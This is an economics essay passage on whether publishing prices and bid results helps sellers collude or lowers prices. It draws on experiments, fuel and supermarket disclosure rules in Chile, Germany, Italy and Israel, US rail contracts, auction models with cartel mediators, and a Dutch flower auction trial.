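Experiments can fill some of the gaps in the Danish evidence, because the researcher decides what each seller can see.

Davis and Holt (1998), in *Conspiracies and Secret Discounts in Laboratory Markets*, let sellers conspire to fix prices and varied whether they could give individual buyers a discount from the posted price. Without discounts, the conspirators almost always found a price near the monopoly level and kept to it. With secret discounts, they found it much harder to sustain an agreement, and transaction prices tended to fall towards the competitive level. Sellers could conspire in both cases, so the result supports Stigler fairly directly.

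Davis and Holt also ran markets with secret discounts in which the sellers learned afterwards how much had been sold. Prices fell to competitive levels less consistently in these markets. The sellers still couldn't see one another's discounts, but the sales figures gave them a clue to who had been winning business, as Stigler had expected sellers to use such figures. A disclosure policy that hides prices but publishes quantities may therefore still help sellers collude.

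*Conspiracies and Secret Price Discounts in the Marketplace* (List and Price, 2005) studies collusion in an existing market where buyers and sellers bargained with one another, rather than in one created for a laboratory experiment. When sellers had no chance to conspire, the standard theory of competition described the results well. When they could conspire and saw contract prices perfectly, prices were considerably higher than under competition, and they sold considerably less. When they could conspire but had only imperfect signals of one another's prices, the results fell in between.

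When sellers had imperfect information about prices, their conspiracy weakened, but the market did not return to full competition. This middle result matters because most real markets are probably somewhere in that range. Average prices were also lower in periods when experienced buyers took part than in periods when only inexperienced ones traded. Buyers can improve their own skills without waiting for a change in disclosure policy.

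Both experiments let sellers conspire, so they show that information helps sellers keep an agreement they could discuss, but not whether publishing prices can create an understanding among sellers who have never talked. There is no evidence that the Danish producers talked, and if they did not, publication would have had to create the understanding as well as help sustain it.

### Agreeing on prices that few customers pay

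Stigler's argument seems to imply that coordinating list prices is pointless if sellers can give secret discounts. Defendants in price-fixing cases have often said so. A member of a European thread cartel told the authorities that its list prices were "essentially 'fictitious'", because only very small customers paid them. American courts have disagreed with one another on the question. In 1992 one appeals court thought that list prices would be an awkward tool for collusion in fibreglass, since customers got individual discounts. In 2014 another court accepted that coordinated list prices for polyurethane had presumably raised the starting point for negotiations.

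Recent economic theory gives the second court some support. *Using List Prices to Collude or to Compete* (Cussen and Montero, 2024) describes two earlier models in which list prices affect what buyers finally pay. In one, by Harrington, sales staff find it unpleasant to give large discounts, so a higher list price leads to a higher negotiated price. In the other, by Harrington and Ye, nobody pays the list price, but buyers treat it as a sign of the seller's costs. If all sellers post high list prices, a buyer may conclude that costs are high and accept a higher price.

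That trick should work best when buyers do not suspect a cartel, and fail when they think one is likely. Heggedal, Moen and Riis (2023), in *Collusion through list prices*, tested it in a laboratory with a buyer and two suppliers whose costs may be low or high. In the underlying theory, an honest low-cost supplier posts a low list price, while a cartel always posts two high ones. A buyer who sees two high list prices should believe them and offer a high price if the chance of a cartel is below one half, but offer a low price if it is above.

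In Cussen and Montero's own model, a high list price for small customers raises the negotiated price for large ones, even if no buyer is fooled. Egg producers, for example, sell to small grocers, who mostly pay the list price, and to supermarket chains, which negotiate discounts. If the producers announce a high list price first, the supermarkets know that the grocers they compete with will have to charge more. That makes eggs more profitable for the supermarkets, and the producers can bargain for part of the gain. Producers can set high list prices together, and each can then check the others' prices before negotiations start. But each can also do it alone, because a public announcement commits it not to offer the grocers a better deal later.

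Egg producers in Chile published their list prices every Monday in the country's main newspaper until the competition authority had this stopped in October 2018. They still gave out list prices by email, telephone and internet, but at different times and less openly. List prices then fell by 15 per cent, and the prices paid by large buyers such as supermarkets fell by 4 per cent, so negotiated discounts had not fully protected those buyers. It is harder to say whether the producers had been colluding, because Cussen and Montero's model predicts that both prices would fall in either case.

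Coordinated list prices can't explain the jump in Danish concrete prices, because the list prices were already public and rarely changed. But they may have kept prices somewhat higher all along. A builder who got 25 per cent off in 1993 was still bargaining down from a list price, and the two largest producers had set theirs at almost the same level.

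## Why has price publication raised prices in some markets and lowered them in others?

The Danish study had neither earlier prices nor a comparison market. Studies of other disclosure rules usually have at least one of these, and their results conflict. Margins at Chilean petrol stations rose after the government put pump prices online, while German stations lowered their prices after a very similar rule.

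### More shoppers and faster rivals

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €1,000. One cuts its price by 2 cents. If a tenth of the other station's customers notice and switch, the station that cut its price sells 11,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earns €880, so the cut loses money. If four-tenths switch, it sells 14,000 litres and earns €1,120. But it earns the extra €120 a day only until the other station matches the cut, after which both earn €800. If a website shows everyone both prices, more drivers switch, but the other station also reacts sooner. If it matches the cut within minutes, the cut doesn't pay, however many drivers use the website.

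Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, models both effects together. Two petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a road. Some drivers know both prices, while the others pick a station without knowing either. If the stations are identical and compete, each charges t/φ above cost, where t is the cost of driving the whole road and φ is the share of informed drivers. Doubling that share halves the competitive margin. This makes the punishment for undercutting harsher, but in Luco's calculations the price the stations can sustain by colluding still falls as more drivers become informed. That price rises when the stations detect undercutting sooner. If stations adopt a price website faster than drivers do, prices first rise and later fall.

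Publication can also lower prices where nobody is colluding. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) models a market in which sellers already know one another's prices. Some buyers, the shoppers, know every price and go to the cheapest seller. The rest visit one seller at random and pay its price, up to v above cost. No single price is stable. If all sellers charged the same price above cost, one could win every shopper by charging slightly less, and if all charged cost, one could earn more by charging the maximum to the non-shoppers who visited it. Sellers therefore keep varying their prices, and each price they use must earn them the same profit on average. A seller charging the maximum serves only its share of the non-shoppers, so with N sellers and a share φ of shoppers, it earns v(1 − φ)/N per buyer in the market. Across all N sellers, this means the average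 buyer pays v(1 − φ) above cost, which falls as the share of shoppers rises.

Publication lowers prices more where fewer buyers were already informed, because less of the information goes to people who already had it. Suppose v is 100 and publication reaches a random fifth of all buyers. If 15 per cent were shoppers before, 32 per cent are afterwards, and the average payment above cost falls by 17, from 85 to 68. If 30 per cent were shoppers before, 44 per cent are afterwards, and the average payment above cost falls by 14, from 70 to 56.

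### Petrol stations in Chile and Germany

From March 2012, Chilean petrol stations had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. Santiago joined first and the rest of the country followed by July, so Luco could compare stations already on the website with those that weren't yet. The data cover six large cities from 2010 to 2013. Margins on the most common grade of petrol rose by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9 per cent. The estimate stays between 8 and 11 per cent whichever city Luco leaves out, and most of the rise had already happened by August 2012.

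Margins rose by around 12 per cent in the poorest areas but fell by 4 per cent in the richest. Luco also had records of where people were when they looked up prices on a smartphone app. When the analysis included these records, local income no longer made a statistically significant difference, which suggests that the change in margins depended on how much people searched.

The evidence on search is weaker than the 9 per cent estimate, though. Margins rose with search where people searched little, and fell with it only where they searched a lot. Luco's model can produce this pattern if stations react to the website before drivers do. But high prices may also make people search, and the app's records don't distinguish a driver from a station manager checking on rivals. If managers made many of the searches in areas where few drivers used the app, we would expect margins to rise with search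 there.

Chilean drivers had little to gain from searching for cheaper fuel. Luco estimates that someone who filled a 50-litre tank every week would save between 8 and 38 dollars a year by going to the cheapest station nearby instead of a random one. The average station earned about 27,000 dollars more in 2013 because of the higher margins.

Germany introduced its rule in the autumn of 2013. Stations must report price changes in real time to the Bundeskartellamt, the German cartel office, which passes them on to consumer information services, according to its page *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. Montag and colleagues compared German stations with French ones, which had been reporting their prices to a public website since 2007. They gave more weight to the French stations whose earlier prices had moved most like the German ones. Relative to France, German petrol prices fell by 2.7 per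 cent and diesel prices by 1.8 per cent.

The same stations sell both fuels, so the smaller fall for diesel probably comes from differences between the drivers. Diesel drivers travel almost twice as far in a year, so they have more reason to know where fuel is cheap. Before the rule, they also reported about 64 per cent more prices per car to a voluntary price app. The model predicts a smaller fall when buyers are better informed.

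The study's results in cents look inconsistent across accounts. Montag's short summary gives a fall of four to six cents a litre for petrol and two to four for diesel, while the 2023 paper reports that margins fell by about three cents for petrol and two for diesel. Much of the difference comes from tax. Petrol cost about €1.60 a litre before the rule, so a fall of 2.7 per cent is 4.3 cents with value-added tax, or 3.6 cents without it. All these figures describe prices at five in the afternoon, when Germans buy the most fuel. A simpler before-and-after comparison of industry margins that leaves out France gives a fall of only one to two cents. Margins had averaged about 11 cents, so the rule probably cut them by between a tenth and a little over a quarter.

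The effect was largest in January 2014, when public interest in fuel-price apps was still high, and then settled at 1 to 2 per cent for both fuels. That April, a Munich radio station began broadcasting the cheapest local prices several times a day. Petrol prices in its broadcast area fell by another 0.2 per cent and diesel prices by 0.5 per cent. This supports the idea that informing drivers lowers prices, but the model predicts a larger fall for petrol than for diesel.

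### Motorway signs and supermarket shelves

Todesco's *Fuel Price Signs on Motorways Allow Us to Save 15 Million Euros* describes electronic signs, introduced on Italian motorways in 2007, that show drivers the fuel prices at the next four service areas. Before that, drivers had to leave the motorway to find out what a station charged.

*Price Transparency and Retail Prices* (Rossi and Chintagunta, 2016) compares prices before and after the signs went up. Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices* reports an average fall of one cent a litre, or about 20 per cent of the stations' margins. Half of the fall came from the sign that listed a station's own price beside those of its nearest neighbours, and half came from signs elsewhere on the same road. An earlier version of the study, *Price Advertising and Retail Competition* (Rossi, 2013), also reports that drivers became more sensitive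 to price differences and bought more fuel. But prices remained about as far apart as before, and fewer than 10 per cent of drivers used the signs effectively.

Israel required its supermarket chains to post all their prices online. *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Rigbi and Ater, 2017) compares prices in ordinary shops before and after the rule with several control groups, and finds that they fell by 4 to 5 per cent. The chains also charged far fewer different prices for the same item. A later version, *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Ater and Rigbi, 2018), reports that prices declined as more people used comparison websites, and that media coverage encouraged chains to charge less. Prices fell less for products that shoppers had probably already compared closely, such as popular items and goods in heavy-discount chains. Like the German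 difference between petrol and diesel, this suggests that publication helps buyers less when they are already well informed.

Newspapers and discount chains may have mattered as much as individual shoppers. Few people compare hundreds of grocery prices, but a journalist can do it once for many readers. Montag and colleagues note that low-price chains used the published figures to make their advertising more believable.

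### Grain contracts on American railways

American railways sold grain transport quite differently from how petrol stations sell fuel, because a 1980 law let the railways sign confidential contracts with individual shippers. Small shippers complained that large ones got better terms, and in 1986 Congress ordered the railways to disclose more about these contracts.

Fuller, Ruppel and Bessler (1990), in *Effect of Contract Disclosure on Price*, found that rail rates in the Plains began to rise after the new rules took effect. They concluded that disclosure, together with greater reliance on public tariffs, had made it easier for the few railways to coordinate.

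But the railways did not publish their contract rates. Ruppel and Fuller (1992), in *Information Impacts and Determinants of Information Selection*, explain that the public part of a contract listed the shipper, the route, the volume, the duration and the tariff that would apply without the contract. To learn the actual rate, another shipper had to petition for it and show that the contract affected its business and that it could accept the same terms. A rival railway could see who had a contract but not how large the discount was, whereas the Danish producers could see their rivals' discounts.

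The rise in rates has other possible causes. Ruppel and Fuller mention higher grain exports and higher labour and fuel costs. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Effects of Disclosure Requirements on Railroad Grain Transportation Contracts* (1992) dates the end of a long surplus of grain wagons to late 1987 and 1988, and says rates then turned upwards for the first time in the decade. Without a comparison group, the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from that of a wagon shortage. The same report, which draws on interviews with railways and shippers, concludes that disclosure pushed contract rates down, because shippers could threaten to demand the details of other contracts.

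Disclosure probably discouraged contracts. McMullen (1991), in *Determinants of Wheat Transportation Rates for Pacific Northwest Shippers*, reports that the number of new grain contracts fell from 2,932 in 1986 to 1,695 in 1988, while contracts for other goods rose from 12,306 to 13,845. Earlier evidence had suggested that contracts lowered rates, but in a sample of 60 grain elevators in early 1989, those with rail contracts paid no less for transport than those without. The discounts may have disappeared because other shippers could now ask for the same terms, though some shippers may have given up a discount in return for a guaranteed supply of wagons.

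Ruppel and Fuller tried to remove these complications with a laboratory market, in which three student buyers and three student sellers bargained by telephone. When everyone received a list of the previous round's trades, selling prices rose somewhat. When each trader could ask about only two trades, which is closer to the American rule, disclosure had no detectable effect. The sellers who could choose what to ask about used 7 of their 48 requests to learn about other sellers, and mostly asked about buyers. The sellers played only a few rounds and had little time to learn to collude, so the experiment is not a strong test of monitoring. Still, the railway case is much weaker evidence than the Chilean case that disclosure raises prices.

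### Which conditions mattered?

The table sets out the conditions that might explain the different results.

| Market | How sellers set prices | What rivals could already see | Buyers' use of the information | Change after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Negotiated | List prices, not discounts | Unknown | Published prices up 15–20% |
| US rail grain | Negotiated | Tariffs, not contract rates | Some shippers used it to bargain | Rates up, cause unclear |
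| Chilean petrol | Posted | Pump prices, by visiting | Low on average, very uneven | Margins up 9% |
| German fuel | Posted | Pump prices, which big brands checked several times a day | Widespread use of apps | Prices down 1.8–2.7% |
| Italian motorway fuel | Posted | Pump prices, by visiting | Under 10% of drivers used it effectively | Margins down about 20% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Posted | Shelf prices, by visiting | Comparison sites and the media | Prices down 4–5% |

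Within countries, the effect of publishing prices depended a good deal on how much buyers used the information. Margins fell in the parts of Chile where people searched most, and Israeli prices fell as more shoppers used comparison sites. How easily app developers could get the data may also explain part of the difference between Chile and Germany. Montag points out that it was easier in Germany, and that the German cartel office listed 44 websites and apps after a year.

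The model with shoppers and non-shoppers fits Italy less well. If nobody was informed before the signs and 10 per cent of drivers were afterwards, the model predicts that the average margin would fall by 10 per cent, but it fell by about twice that. Perhaps stations cut their prices because they overestimated how many drivers would compare them, in which case the effect might fade as stations learned how few did.

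Heavier use of a price service does not always mean a larger fall in prices. German diesel drivers looked up prices more than petrol drivers did, yet diesel prices fell less. The number of buyers who learn something new seems to predict the fall in prices better than the number who use the service.

A disclosure rule can also change how many buyers compare prices. Stühmeier, in *Price Disclosure Rules and Consumer Price Comparison*, shows in a model that compulsory reporting helps buyers if they keep comparing prices as much as before, but that it can lead them to compare less, and prices may then end up higher. This could happen, for example, if prices move closer together, so that buyers gain less from comparing them. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) finds that a more recent German reform made prices easier to search but raised average margins. The reform closely resembles Austria's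 rule and lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. The finding covers only a few weeks of high energy prices, and the reform changed when stations could raise prices, not what they had to publish.

German fuel sellers knew more about their rivals' prices before publication than Danish concrete producers did. The large German fuel companies had required their stations to report local rivals' prices several times a day, so they learned little from the new database, whereas Danish producers saw one another's discounts for the first time.

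It is less clear that this separates Germany from Chile. A Chilean station manager could also drive past a rival and read its prices, and 89 per cent of Chilean stations changed theirs only about once a week. The website may have cut the time needed to notice a price change from days to minutes, but in the simple model of collusion applied earlier to Danish concrete, a few days hardly matter. The website may have helped stations more by giving them a shared view of the whole market. In later work with Jorge Lemus, Luco found that after disclosure some stations, often those of the largest brand, became price leaders, and that margins rose in their markets.

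Sellers may also need a long time to learn how to use published prices, as petrol stations in Perth, Australia, apparently did. The main German estimates cover less than a year after the rule began, so they can't rule out a later rise.

The number of sellers doesn't reliably predict whether publication will lower prices. In Germany, stations with no rival within five kilometres cut their prices least, and more rivals meant a slightly larger fall. Montag suggests that disclosure works best with at least three competitors. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), the final version of the study, lists a high number of sellers among the conditions that help. But in Israel prices fell mainly at supermarkets that faced weaker local competition, and in Chile the number of nearby rivals made no significant difference. In the model from the 2023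 German paper, the average price buyers pay doesn't depend on the number of sellers.

The German and Israeli results may both be right. A lone petrol station has no nearby rival for drivers to compare it with. An Israeli supermarket with few local rivals belonged to a chain that probably charged less elsewhere, and customers could now see those lower prices. If the chain responded by charging the same price in more of its shops, prices would fall most where local competition had been weak.

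The cases divide most clearly by how sellers set prices. Prices rose in both markets where customers negotiated, and fell in three of the four where sellers posted a price for everyone. This makes sense because any driver who sees a low pump price can pay it, so publishing it brings the station more customers. A builder who reads about someone else's discount still has to bargain for the same discount, and the producer has more reason to refuse once its prices are public. Graboyes and McBirney warn in *Price Transparency in Healthcare* that published prices could help sellers of medical care collude too.

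A laboratory study by James Hong and Charles Plott, which Ruppel and Fuller describe, supports the same distinction. It tested a proposal to make American barge operators file any rate change 15 days in advance. With advance filing, prices were higher and operators carried less than when they negotiated rates privately.

However, this rule rests on only two negotiated markets. In one of them, the railways never published the negotiated rates, and disclosure may not have caused the price rise. Chilean petrol stations posted their prices for everyone, but their margins still rose.

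## What do sellers learn from a published bid result?

Governments buy much of what they need, from road repairs to office cleaning, through sealed bids. Each seller submits one price for one contract, the lowest bid usually wins, and the buyer decides how much of the result to publish. A published winning bid can't attract more customers the way a petrol station's posted price can, because it applies to only one contract. The buyer has already read every bid, so only the other bidders and anyone who wants to check that the award was honest learn something from publication.

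Stigler called sealed bids, opened in public with every bidder's name and price, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". A concrete producer might hide a discount to a builder for months, but if it bids low for a public contract, the other cartel members find out when the bids are opened. A bid result can show who won, what the winner bid and what the losers bid. A buyer can publish some of this information and withhold the rest, so it matters which parts a cartel needs.

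### What a cartel can charge under each policy

*Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) answers this question for a simple auction. All n bidders have the same cost, which everyone knows and which the model sets to 0. The buyer will pay at most its reserve price of 1, so a price of 0.6 is 60 per cent of the way from cost to the reserve price. The lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, and the buyer breaks ties at random. If the bidders compete, the price falls to 0.

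A cartel can make a deviating bidder lose at most x. This loss is usually the profit the bidder would have made in later auctions if collusion had continued, but it can include other harms. Some industrial cartels made members pay into a common fund and kept the money of any member that cheated, and the leaders of one large petrol cartel relied partly on threats and harassment.

If the buyer publishes only the winner's identity, the cartel can pick a winner in advance and have the others bid slightly more. A bidder whose turn it is to lose earns nothing by obeying. If it undercuts the chosen winner, it collects almost the whole price but is then punished, so it will obey only if the price is no higher than x. The cartel can't avoid this limit by having everyone bid the same and letting the buyer draw lots, because the other bidders couldn't tell whether the winner had undercut them or won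 the draw.

Drawing lots does work if the buyer also publishes the winning bid. Everyone bids the same price p and wins one time in n, so each earns p/n on average. A bidder that goes slightly lower wins for certain, but everyone can see that the winning bid is not p. It earns p − x. Obeying is at least as profitable if

p/n ≥ p − x, or p ≤ nx/(n − 1).

The highest price is therefore nx/(n − 1), capped at 1 because the buyer won't pay more. It is above x because a bidder that might win honestly has less to gain from cheating than one certain to lose.

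In this model, publishing the losing bids as well as the winning one doesn't help a cartel, provided the bidders have nobody to advise them privately, although Stigler's remark implies that it would. An undercut is worth making only if it wins the contract, and then the winning bid already exposes it. For more than two bidders, Ortner and colleagues prove the result on the condition that every bidder expects to make some profit. If some bidders expect none, the average price can be higher than nx/(n − 1), but never higher than 2x.

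The result depends on the firms knowing each other's costs. A cartel in the model can agree in advance exactly what the winning bid should be, so any other winning bid proves that someone cheated. In real procurement, a low winning bid may come from a firm that had idle equipment that month, and the losing bids might then help the others judge whether the winner cheated. Ortner and colleagues suspect that their result would still hold if the cartel first held a private auction to decide who should win and at what price, but they don't prove it.

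### How a mediator can use the losing bids

The losing bids become valuable once the cartel has a mediator, a third party that privately tells each colluding seller what to bid. Ortner and colleagues mention a ring of stamp dealers whose mediator was a New York taxi driver. The driver collected the dealers' bids for an internal auction and then bid for the winner in the real one, for $30 an hour plus $50 per auction from each participant. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) examines in detail a ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori, where a trade association advised construction firms.

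A mediator helps by keeping each bidder unsure whether it will win. Without a mediator, two bidders facing a maximum punishment of 0.3 can keep the price at 0.3 if the buyer publishes only the winner's identity, and at 0.6 if it publishes the winning bid or all the bids.

Now suppose a mediator tells both bidders to bid 0.9 in half the auctions. In the other half, it tells one of them, picked at random, to bid somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and tells the other to bid 0.9. Neither bidder knows what the other was told. A bidder told to bid 0.9 can work out that its rival was told the same two times in three. If both obey, they tie in those cases, so the bidder wins one time in three and earns 0.3 on average.

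The bidder could instead bid just under 0.9 and win two times in three, for an average of about 0.6, but its bid would be public and the punishment of 0.3 would reduce that to 0.3. It could also bid just under 0.6 and be sure of winning, but the punishment would again leave it with 0.3. The mediator can spread the lower instructions so that every bid in between also earns 0.3. So the bidder can't gain by disobeying, and the average winning price is about 0.81.

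This scheme fails if the buyer hides the losing bids. A bidder that cheated and lost would then go unpunished, because the winning bid would be the one the mediator had recommended. A bidder that bid just under 0.9 would be punished only two times in three and would earn about 0.4, more than it gets by obeying. The scheme also fails if the instructions leak. A bidder that knew its rival was about to bid 0.8 could bid 0.79 and keep 0.49 after the punishment, instead of losing the contract.

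Better schemes exist, but they are complicated. A general upper limit on the average price with two bidders is 2√(x − x²), or about 0.92 when x is 0.3. A more exact calculation in the same paper lowers this limit to about 0.88, which the cartel can reach if the mediator can enter a losing bid of its own just above the winning one. So publishing the losing bids would let a cartel with a mediator raise the average price from 0.6 to somewhere between 0.81 and 0.88.

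The table applies the general formulas to larger numbers of bidders, with the punishment still at 0.3.

| What the buyer publishes | Highest average winning price | 2 bidders | 4 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's identity | x | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Identity and winning bid | nx/(n − 1), at most 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| All bids, no mediator, all bidders expect a profit | nx/(n − 1), at most 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
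| All bids, with a mediator | Between two limits | 0.81–0.92 | 0.61–0.78 | 0.54–0.71 |

A mediator doesn't help a cartel under the first two policies. With ten bidders, publishing the winning bid makes little difference, but publishing the losing bids lets a cartel with a mediator charge well over 50% more. Holding the punishment at 0.3 overstates what large cartels can charge, though, because a bidder that expects to win one contract in ten has less future profit to lose than one that expects to win one in two.

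Few cartels are likely to reach these limits. The best schemes require a mediator that draws bids at random from a carefully chosen distribution and never steers the draw towards higher prices. Software might do this better than a human go-between. Ortner and colleagues suspect that current pricing algorithms don't randomize in this way, though a shared one could in principle. In a later paper, *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study a pricing algorithm that several firms share and that observes demand or costs. The firms earn the most when the algorithm discloses only part of this information to them. A mediator may therefore be useful to a cartel partly because it withholds information from the sellers.

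The mediated schemes also produce patterns in the bids. In the best scheme for two bidders, there is always a clear gap between a low winning bid and the losing bid, while at higher prices the two bids are sometimes exactly equal. Chassang and colleagues had found a similar gap in actual bids. Ortner and colleagues also show that even a very weak cartel should sometimes charge the full reserve price. One very high winning bid is therefore poor evidence that a cartel is strong or that the next price will be high.

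### How much patience does secrecy demand?

The value of x isn't really fixed. If the punishment is a return to competition, its size depends on the cartel's profits, which depend on the price. The jump from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore doesn't show that a buyer with two bidders could halve the price by hiding the winning bid.

If the cartel price is p and the bidders share the contracts equally, each earns p/n per auction on average. Losing that in every later auction costs, in today's money,

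x = δ/(1 − δ) × p/n,

where δ is the discount factor from one auction to the next. When the buyer publishes only the winner's identity, p can't be higher than x. Substituting for x gives

p ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × p/n, or δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

When it also publishes the winning bid, p can be as high as nx/(n − 1), and the same substitution gives δ ≥ (n − 1)/n. This is also the condition for collusion in the earlier model when rivals detect a price cut after one period.

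The price cancels out of the condition for collusion whether or not the winning bid is published, so bidders patient enough to collude at all can charge the full reserve price. Hiding the winning bid only raises the patience they need. The required discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with two bidders, and from 0.75 to 0.80 with four. Four bidders with a discount factor of 0.78 would therefore have to stop colluding, but most other groups would collude either way or not at all.

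If there is one auction a year and the discount factor is 0.95, up to 20 bidders could collude when the buyer publishes the winning bid. If it publishes only the winner's name, the limit is 19. With monthly auctions, the difference would matter even less.

Secrecy has more effect on bidders that are close to the limit of being able to collude, especially if the cartel has some other way of punishing them. Suppose four bidders have a discount factor of 0.7, slightly too low for collusion under either policy, but any bidder that cheats also forfeits a deposit worth 0.05. By the same equation, they could sustain a low price under either policy, but it would be 0.30 if the buyer published the winning bid and only 0.12 if it published just the winner's name.

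A mediator makes a bigger difference. Two bidders with a discount factor of 0.45 couldn't sustain any collusion on their own, even if they saw every bid. With a mediator and public bids, a scheme like the one above could keep the average price at about 0.96. Few firms would discount the future that heavily because of interest alone. At 5 per cent a year, a factor of 0.45 would mean waiting more than 15 years for the next contract. But a firm could easily discount the next contract that heavily if it thought there was a better-than-even chance of not getting one. Losing bids are therefore most useful to a cartel that expects little future business and would otherwise collapse.

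A buyer also can't always control how much bidders know. If there are only two bidders and the contract is awarded, the loser knows who won even if the buyer withholds the name. If there are more than two, the bidder whose turn it was to win still knows that another firm took the contract. It may not know which one, but it can retaliate by bidding low against all of them.

### Softer bidding without a cartel

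Laboratory auctions suggest that disclosing losing bids carries more risk than the model implies. In *Procurement and Information Feedback*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (1999) considered a government that regularly buys from construction firms and can choose what to tell them after each purchase. Their participants bid in a sealed-bid auction for ten periods, against randomly drawn opponents each time. Prices stayed above the level that theory predicts when bidders learned the losing bids from earlier periods, but moved towards that level when they didn't.

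This is hard to explain as ordinary collusion. If a participant undercuts a rival and then meets somebody else, the rival has little chance to retaliate, so x in the model is close to 0. Every formula in the table then gives a price at or near 0, whatever the buyer publishes and with or without a mediator. The model therefore predicts that publishing losing bids would make no difference under these conditions, but it did.

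Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest that the bidders used prices as signals. A high bid that loses anyway costs its bidder little, but if others see it, they may expect high bids in the next period too. A bidder who expects a rival to bid around 60 can win with 55 and has no reason to bid 10. High bids then encourage more high bids, although nobody has promised anything or punished anyone. If only the winning bids are public, bidders see just the lowest offers and learn to expect tough competition.

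This is close to tacit collusion, and might become it if the same firms met repeatedly. The definition used so far requires sellers to hold back from cutting prices because they expect the others to respond. In this experiment, they may have held back only because they expected the others to bid high. The buyer pays more either way, but breaking up a cartel would not change sellers' expectations of high bids.

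In *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback in First Price Auctions* (2004), Ockenfels and Selten found an effect in the same direction but explained it differently. Their bidders were buyers who each knew what the object was worth to them, so less competitive bidding meant lower prices. Auctions that showed the losing bids earned the auctioneer less than auctions that didn't.

In their theory, bidders look back at each auction and ask what would have been better. Suppose a bidder values an object at 100, bids 80 and wins. If the auctioneer announces that the next bid was 60, the winner knows that 61 would have been enough and is likely to bid less next time. A bidder who never sees the 60 doesn't feel this regret. A loser can regret having bid too little if it sees a winning price below its own valuation. Publishing only the winning bid therefore prevents the regret that lowers bids but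 not the regret that raises them. The theory also allows for bidders who care how they did compared with others.

The same reasoning should apply in reverse in procurement, where the lowest bid wins. A builder that wins a contract at 70 and then reads that the next bid was 90 will probably bid higher next time. This does not depend on a rival's cooperation or fear of retaliation, so it could happen even if the builder never faces the same competitor twice.

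Rational firms can also have reason to bid less aggressively when the buyer publishes more. If a bid reveals something about a firm's costs that rivals can use in the next auction, the firm may hold back in the early rounds. In a model of repeated auctions by Bergemann and Hörner, the auctioneer earns most when each bidder learns only whether it has won. In Tu's model of two successive auctions, the auctioneer earns more by announcing only the winning bid than by announcing the losing bids too.

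Milgrom and Weber set out an older argument for disclosure in 1982. Suppose several firms bid to dig a tunnel and none is sure how hard the rock is. Each worries that if it wins, it will be because it was the most optimistic about the rock, so it adds a safety margin to its bid. If the firms can learn from one another's bids, they worry less and can bid closer to their costs. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* points out that the usual case for revealing information during an auction assumes that the bidders aren't colluding. The argument also requires that firms get the information before they bid, so last year's results would help with this year's tunnel only if the rock were similar.

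### Chrysanthemums without names

The best field evidence on winners' names comes from the Dutch flower auctions, where wholesalers and other traders bid to buy cut flowers from growers. A clock starts at a high price and runs down until a bidder presses a button. That bidder chooses how much of the lot to take at that price, and the clock restarts for the rest. In a typical lot, four buyers might each take a share within five seconds. The screen normally shows each winner's identification number, and firms often keep the same number for years.

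In *Information Transparency in B2B Auction Markets*, Lu, Gupta and colleagues had the auction remove the winner's number from one chrysanthemum clock from 19 November to 7 December 2012. Nothing else about the sale changed. They compared its prices with those at another site about 60 kilometres away, where the numbers stayed on the screen. The comparison used 31,848 sales of one kind of chrysanthemum from 18 growers who supplied both sites every day.

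The average price rose by about 18 per cent at the site that hid the winners' numbers and 11 per cent at the other, so most of the rise was unrelated to the experiment. After allowing for differences in the flowers, the growers and the day of the week, Lu and colleagues estimate that hiding the winners raised prices by about 6 per cent. Once the site showed the numbers again, the price difference between the sites returned to its earlier level. Secrecy benefited the growers, who were the sellers, at the bidders' expense. If the same thing happened in procurement, where the bidders are the sellers, hiding winners' names would lower the price the buyer pays.

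The estimate holds up well to the checks Lu and colleagues ran. It is about 7 per cent for bidders who bought throughout the eight weeks, so a change in who turned up is unlikely to explain it. It appears among both online bidders and those in the hall. The two sites' prices had also moved together in the three weeks beforehand. When Lu and colleagues assigned sales to the two sites at random a hundred times, they never found a significant effect. But this doesn't rule out a local event in those three weeks, such as a few large orders near one site, and more sales could not fully remove that doubt with only one clock at one site.

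The model of collusion doesn't predict this result either. The price and quantity of each sale were still visible, and only the name was removed. In the model, when the winning bid is published, everyone bids the same, and the cartel reacts whenever the winning bid differs from the agreed one, whoever made it. Real bidders might use the name to single out a cheat, as Aarhus concrete producers could have done with the Danish figures, so removing it could weaken a cartel.

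Lu and colleagues considered this and found more support for a simpler explanation. Bidders who could see the numbers seem to have watched particular competitors and copied them, which kept prices down without any agreement. If a wholesaler that usually knows the market had just paid 26 cents, its competitors could wait for the clock to reach a similar price. Once the numbers were hidden, bidders couldn't tell whose price was worth copying and had to go by the most recent sales.

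More than 300 bidders won flowers at the experimental site in each part of the study, which also makes a general conspiracy implausible, although a few large wholesalers could have colluded. Copying is especially useful when a bidder has only a second or two to decide. A construction firm preparing a bid has weeks and its own cost estimates, so it would probably rely less on a competitor's last price. The flower auction is good evidence that names can matter, but I do not expect the 6 per cent to carry over to road repairs.

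### Evidence from public contracts

Comparable evidence from public procurement is scarce. A good test would need a government to publish losing bids for some contracts and withhold them for similar ones, because a uniform rule leaves nothing to compare. Lu and colleagues note that markets rarely experiment with their own rules, and that freedom-of-information law often requires American public buyers to disclose every bidder's name and bid.

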